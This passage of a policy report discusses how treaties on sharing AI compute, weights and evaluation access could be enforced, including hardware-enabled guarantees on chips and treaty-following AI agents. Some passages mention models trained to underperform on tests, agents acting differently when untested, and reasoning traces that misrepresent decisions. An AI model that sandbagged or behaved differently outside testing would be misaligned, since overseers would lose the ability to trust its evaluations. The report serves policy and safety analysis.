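A deposit that is too large gives the obligee a reason to reject good deliveries. If the price of compute halves before the first delivery, the obligee is owed compute worth $60 million but would receive $120 million if the obligor defaulted. The treaty could limit the obligee's payout to the cost of replacing the missing compute and send the rest of the deposit to an international fund.

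A deposit of chips would rise in value along with the debt. However, a third party that held enough working chips to secure the debt could simply fulfil it by letting the obligee use them.

Escrow may suit weights better, because the obligor can set a copy aside and keep using its own. A third party would test the copy, store it and release it on an agreed date, so the obligor could not refuse at the last moment. The third party could still leak the weights or give in to pressure from the obligor's government, and the stored model would fall behind newer ones before its release.

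### Compute on the obligee's territory

A party that owes chips could place them in the recipient's country. To default, it would have to switch off or remove running chips, whereas a party that keeps its chips at home could default by doing nothing. Scher and colleagues mention a related option, in which parties move important AI infrastructure to third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Placing chips with the recipient to secure delivery is an inference from that idea.

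Both sides can still defect, the host by seizing the chips and the owner by withholding spare parts, software updates and engineers. The more chips the host has, the safer its supply becomes and the more the owner fears losing them. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the United States keep helping to build secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking it in compute. Such a ceiling would reassure the owner, but a host that wanted a secure supply would press for more chips.

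Seized chips would lose their value fairly soon. Scher and colleagues treat chip sales more leniently than sales of chip-making equipment, because chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can supply a state with chips for many years. By the same reasoning, an obligor takes a smaller risk by placing a data centre abroad than by helping to build a chip factory there.

### Money, shortages and suspension

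Like many commercial contracts, a treaty could set in advance what a supplier must pay for failing to deliver, such as $2 for each missing chip-hour. The recipient would then not have to prove what it could have earned with the compute, and it could try to seize the supplier's money abroad if the supplier refused to pay. But when the price of compute rises, the supplier can profit by paying the fixed sum instead of delivering. If the market price were $6 an hour, a supplier that withheld 5 million chip-hours would pay $10 million and keep compute worth $30 million.

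The payment should therefore be the fixed sum or the current cost of renting equivalent compute, whichever is higher. Even that does little for an obligee that export controls prevent from renting compute. For evaluation access, a better remedy than money is to hold up the training run until inspectors can see what they need, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes.

Priority rules would specify in advance whose use of compute the obligor must cut in a shortage. This is an inference from the vaccine agreements, whose percentage shares shrink automatically when production falls. A percentage share does not help when demand rises, because giving up a tenth of the fleet costs three times as much after the price triples. The treaty could let the obligor postpone deliveries in that case. In the deposit example, a three-month shortage made default profitable with eight deliveries left. If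 the obligor could make the three deliveries due during the shortage after prices returned to normal, it would owe compute worth only $80 million, and the $120 million deposit would again be more than enough to deter default.

The obligee would have to wait, possibly when it needs compute most. The treaty could protect a minimum supply for hospitals and other essential services. An obligor could also abuse the rule by launching a huge training run and calling the result a shortage. To prevent this, a neutral body would have to confirm the shortage from records of the whole fleet, and the rule would have to exclude shortages that the obligor's own new projects caused.

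Suspending benefits works best against parties that receive something valuable. O'Keefe proposes that noncompliant members of an AI agreement could lose access to advanced chips and software. This would hurt a state that imports them, but the United States is the main source of both, so the other members would need a different threat against it.

Other countries may have some leverage over the United States, because it depends on foreign suppliers. O'Keefe notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could agree to restrict supplies if the United States stopped sharing benefits. But they would lose sales, and some of them rely on American military protection. They might take that risk if their own security were directly threatened, but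 would be much less likely to take it over computing time owed to a country in Africa.

Suspension can also punish the wrong people. If members cut off a state's access to AI models, its hospitals and companies may suffer long before its government changes course. Temporary, partial cuts would do less harm and leave members able to threaten harsher ones.

### Whether states should deliver at all

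Some of the people most worried about AI oppose certain deliveries. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access could help hostile governments or terrorists develop weapons. More competitors could also push developers to shorten safety tests. In some models of AI races that they cite, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which leads a follower that would have stayed out to compete.

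A leader that is more careful than its rivals has another reason to refuse, because its lead gives it time for testing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Handing over the weights of the best American model could immediately erase much of that lead.

This objection assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Scher and colleagues doubt that any developer is on course to make superintelligence safe in time, and they accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. Anyone who trusts the leader more than they do has a stronger reason to resist sharing.

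O'Keefe replies that an agreement needs willing members. Safety rules and export controls burden states that did not build the dangerous systems, and shared benefits compensate them. Without enough compensation, those states may prefer Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. Dennis and colleagues similarly expect some countries to avoid agreements that could hold back their own AI industries.

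Scher and colleagues are less concerned about holdouts because they expect the United States and China together to bring in nearly every other state, with sanctions if necessary. That may be right for a country that has no chips, no developers and nothing that either power needs. It is less convincing for a state that makes chip components or could offer cheap electricity to an unmonitored data centre. Such a state can weaken the agreement by staying out, so it can demand a real share of the benefits.

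The danger also depends on what states share. It is greatest for weights, which a recipient can copy and modify, and smaller for access through the provider's own computers, where the provider can limit what users do and watch for misuse. A treaty could therefore offer reluctant states hosted access instead of weights, but the provider could cut off that access at any time. Money carries less risk of misuse, and the provider cannot easily take it back, but Dennis and colleagues note that it may not satisfy countries that want to take part in developing AI.

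## Hardware and software proposed to make sharing hard to withdraw

Some researchers hope to avoid the weaknesses of both hosted access and handed-over weights by building an agreement's terms into the chips. The recipient would run the model on chips in its own territory but could not extract the weights, and the provider could not switch the model off.

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025.

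### How a guarded chip would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. An AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, which can record, encrypt or block them. It also holds a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign a claim such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train". Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the code or the training data.

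The enclosure protects the key. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, the device erases its secrets, and the parties can choose a version that also permanently disables the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the protection needed depends on the promise. Checking what a state has already done with its chips requires only that tampering leave traces. A promise about future use requires the version that disables the chip, because otherwise the owner could break open the enclosure and use the chip without restrictions.

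The guarantee processor's software contains the rules, which might cap the size of a training run or require certain safeguards on a model. The processor accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that under an international agreement, a few major states or blocs would all have to sign any change. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip with expired rules would lock down. If the states or blocs could not agree on a new version, a majority of them could extend the old one.

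The expiry date stops a state from avoiding a new restriction by never updating its chips, but it also lets approvers threaten one another. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension to force concessions from the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres.

Rival states would also need to believe that nobody had built a hidden weakness into the devices. Aarne and Petrie propose open designs and inspectors in the factories. If trust is very low, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and lock down if their outputs did not match. Using two processors might, for example, raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip.

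Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, there would be about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) that the sample included at least one. Sampling protects model weights much less well, because a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it.

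### Placing a model on another state's chips

Suppose a state owes a rival the use of its best model. The rival installs guarded chips in its own data centre, and each chip proves its identity and shows which rules it follows. The state encrypts the model's weights so that only those chips can decrypt them. The chips decrypt the weights inside their enclosures and run the model. The rival's staff can send the model questions and read its answers without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the state that provided it.

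Petrie and colleagues call this "irrevocable private black box access". The provider need not worry that the recipient will remove the model's safeguards or pass the weights to a third country, and the recipient need not worry that the provider will spy on its work or cut off its access.

The provider still loses some relative capability, but the number of guarded chips limits how much its rival can use the model. If one copy of the model needs 32 chips, a recipient with 3,200 of them can run 100 copies at once. The parties could start with 320 chips and add more each month. Guarded chips might let the provider deliver a model in small steps, although this is an inference from the design and nobody has tried it.

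Whether the provider can withdraw the model depends on how the rules are updated. If the rules expire every three months and the provider can block both new rules and extensions, it can shut down the recipient's chips by letting the rules expire. A recipient should therefore insist on a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent minimum that still applies when the other rules expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a baseline could permanently allow a particular model to run with particular safeguards. However, they consider baseline rulesets very hard to build, partly because nobody could reliably correct a mistake in one later. They also warn that a model may turn out to be more dangerous than anyone realised when the authorities approved it.

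Guarded chips do not make the provider share the model in the first place. In principle, the provider's own chips could block any use of a newly trained model until the provider had shared it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party acting like an escrow agent. They think states would probably have to enforce sharing by other means, and that the provider might charge a market price for it.

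The recipient also has no guarantee of getting newer models, or the electricity, spare parts and replacement chips it needs to keep running the old one.

Guarded chips could help a recipient find out whether the provider is holding back a better model. Petrie and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which the devices produce signed records of all their work, including idle time. Ten thousand chips supply 7.3 million chip-hours in a 730-hour month. If the records cover only 6.8 million, the provider has to account for the other 500,000, which it might have used to train an undisclosed model. Compute accounting fails if the provider has a large stock of chips without guarantee processors, and it cannot show whether better training methods let the provider train a stronger model with less compute.

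### Private tests of a model

Guarded chips may be able to enforce evaluation access more directly than they could enforce the delivery of weights. An evaluator could send encrypted tests to a device that holds an encrypted model, and both sides would learn only the results. The evaluator could not copy the weights, and the developer could not train the model to pass those tests. Petrie and colleagues report that others have built a prototype using existing security features.

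The rules could also require a model to be tested at regular intervals during training, and the chips would block further training if it was not. The developer could then refuse access only by giving up the training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors a similar power, but the chips would block training whether or not an inspector was willing to.

An automated test still gives evaluators only narrow access. Developers might train a model to score below its ability on tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Evaluators who receive only a score from a device also cannot question employees or follow up on something odd in the company's records, as METR's staff inside Anthropic can.

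### Operating licences as mutual hostages

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep running and that expires unless an authority renews it. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner could block a shutdown signal.

If each bloc had to license the others' chips, each could disable much of the others' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this veto regularly. They think the threat would help states that had fallen behind to negotiate for a slowdown or for shared technology. They compare the arrangement to a proposal to deter AI races by threatening sabotage, but consider licensing less explosive.

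Licences would make the obligor's own chips an economic hostage that the obligee could disable but not use.

Suppose the obligor owes computing time worth $10 million a month and has 100,000 guarded chips of its own. At $2 an hour per chip, a month's use of those chips is worth $146 million, so losing it would cost far more than making the delivery. If the price of compute tripled, the delivery would cost $30 million, but the month's use of the chips, unlike a cash deposit, would also rise in value, to $438 million.

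The obligor could retaliate by withholding licences from the obligee. If the obligee had only 10,000 chips, it would lose $14.6 million a month, a tenth of what the obligor would lose. This difference makes licences useful to a weaker state awaiting delivery, but it also lets that state demand things the obligor never promised. A state that had secretly found a way around the device on its own chips would be even more dangerous, because it could disable everyone else's chips and keep its own running.

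A treaty could reduce the risk of coercion by letting chips run on a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree before a chip could be disabled. But if the obligor were one of those states, it could license its own chips, and the obligee could not carry out a threat to disable them. Any rule that makes the threat effective therefore also makes coercion possible.

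It would be safer to limit which chips the licences cover. Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto to chips for AI research and letting chips that only run approved models operate under a baseline ruleset. A state could then stop a rival's next training run without shutting down the approved models its hospitals use. The exemption would also have to cover the chips that run a shared model, or the provider could withdraw the model by refusing to license those chips.

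### When defection would pay

Aarne and Petrie also model whether two blocs would keep an agreement to limit dangerous AI development. They give cooperation a value of 1 to each side and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let *w* be the value of winning the race, *p* the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

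*w* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With their main assumptions, *w* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1, defection is worthwhile only if the defector has at least a 74% chance of winning. The table gives the results for other values.

| Value of winning (*w*) | Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Cooperation is stable if the first defector's chance of winning (*q*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
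| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 40% | Stable at any chance |

When *w* is 1.5, cooperation is stable at any value of *q* once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/*w*, or one-third. The appendix gives this threshold as 1/*w*, or two-thirds, but that does not follow from its inequality.

The 10% figure for catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because a race without coordination would probably be more dangerous and could also cause lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. The value of 1.5 for winning is a judgement, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

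They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *q* falls from 74% to about 68%, because defecting and failing would be less bad.

The model was designed for promises of restraint, and a duty to deliver makes cooperation less attractive to the state that must deliver. If sharing reduces the leader's value of cooperation from 1 to 0.9, the limit on *q* falls to 67%. Under the main assumptions, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would reject even an equal agreement. It would accept one if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered enough in return.

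Stronger enforcement does not necessarily make an agreement more stable. If chips only record violations, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once, which keeps the cheater's lead small. A state that gets around chips designed to block violations may gain a larger lead, while its rival's chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable. Such agreements would leave a recipient of model weights less secure, because its access is permanent only if the chips enforce the rules.

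### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could also build treaty terms into the AI agents that carry out their work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that generally follow a state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a named treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for relevant treaty provisions, interpret them, and estimate the risk that its plan would violate them. If the risk exceeded an agreed limit, the agent would refuse and might suggest another plan.

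In the simplest version, each agent interprets the treaty using the Vienna Convention's rules on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Its interpretation guides its own conduct but does not bind the other parties. The parties could instead write special rules of interpretation into the treaty or have the agents follow a tribunal's rulings. A tribunal would be important for deliveries, because agents tend to favour the views of the people they work for. For example, the obligor's agent might decide that old chips satisfy a promise of "computing time" when the obligee's agent disagrees.

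The article calls current AI agents too brittle for this use, though AI systems already do fairly well on some legal tasks. In a 2025 international law competition for students, AI-written arguments received average to superior scores, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. Some of the models the article discusses, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but better legal reasoning would not by itself give a rival state reason to trust an agent.

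Other states would have to verify that an agent follows the treaty when nobody is testing it. They could not fully rely on the reasoning it writes out, which does not always reflect how a model reached a decision. The parties could test the agents together until both accepted the results, then use guarded chips to confirm that the tested version was the one in use. But a state could still give the prohibited work to human officials or, if the treaty covered only some agents, to another department's agents.

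Agents whose main safeguard is refusal can prevent a cyberattack by declining to carry it out, but they are poorly suited to enforcing a duty to deliver. If a government never orders a shipment of chips, its agents have no order to refuse, and the chips are not delivered.

The parties could try to make delivery a condition for something the obligor wants. For example, an agent that schedules work in the obligor's data centre could block the obligor's own training jobs until the obligor had provided the 5 million chip-hours due that month. This is an inference from the proposal, and it would work only if the government left the agent in charge. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states should be legally responsible for their agents because a state can, or should be able to, pause its agents at any moment. A government with that power over the scheduling agent could also stop the deliveries.

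*Treaty-Following AI* notes that a recipient would quickly notice a missing transfer, whereas a ban on using AI to automate AI research could be broken for a long time without outsiders knowing. Treaty-following agents would therefore help most with breaches that are hard to see. The paper suggests that these agents might make promises to share AI benefits nearly irrevocable, but it explains only how they would stop prohibited actions.

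### How close the hardware is

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning huge data centres for 2025–2030 and might still use them for AI development after that. They compared four ways of building it, which differ in speed and security.

Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be the most secure option and the slowest. Adding it to all leading designs was estimated to take one to four years, and it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, chips with the processor would not have replaced the others until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Starting at the beginning of 2027 would move those dates to late 2030 and late 2034.

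Engineers could add guarantee processors to existing chips sooner, for example by replacing the card that connects each chip to the network. But an added part might be easier to separate from the chip it guards. New firmware, the low-level code that controls a device, would be faster still to introduce but would usually require help from the component's manufacturer. Software is the quickest option and relies on whatever security the hardware already has. In 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing software that could provide credible records of how a developer had trained a model.

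Some other components existed by then. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source security designs that engineers could adapt for a guarantee processor. Some AI chips already offered *confidential computing*, which encrypts data to protect it from other users of the machine and from its operator. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that this did not yet work for jobs spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. This limit matters for sharing the largest models, which need many chips at once.

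Physical protection is probably the weakest component, because existing tamper-resistant enclosures may not withstand a determined state that has the chips in its own buildings. A provider could reasonably accept that risk for an older model but not for its best one.

Petrie and colleagues expected demand for the hardware to come partly from companies protecting their models and partly from American export controls. The Biden administration's chip export rule would have required strong protection for model weights in some foreign data centres. The Trump administration dropped the rule a month after the FlexHEG study appeared, removing one of the main reasons for companies to pay for the hardware.
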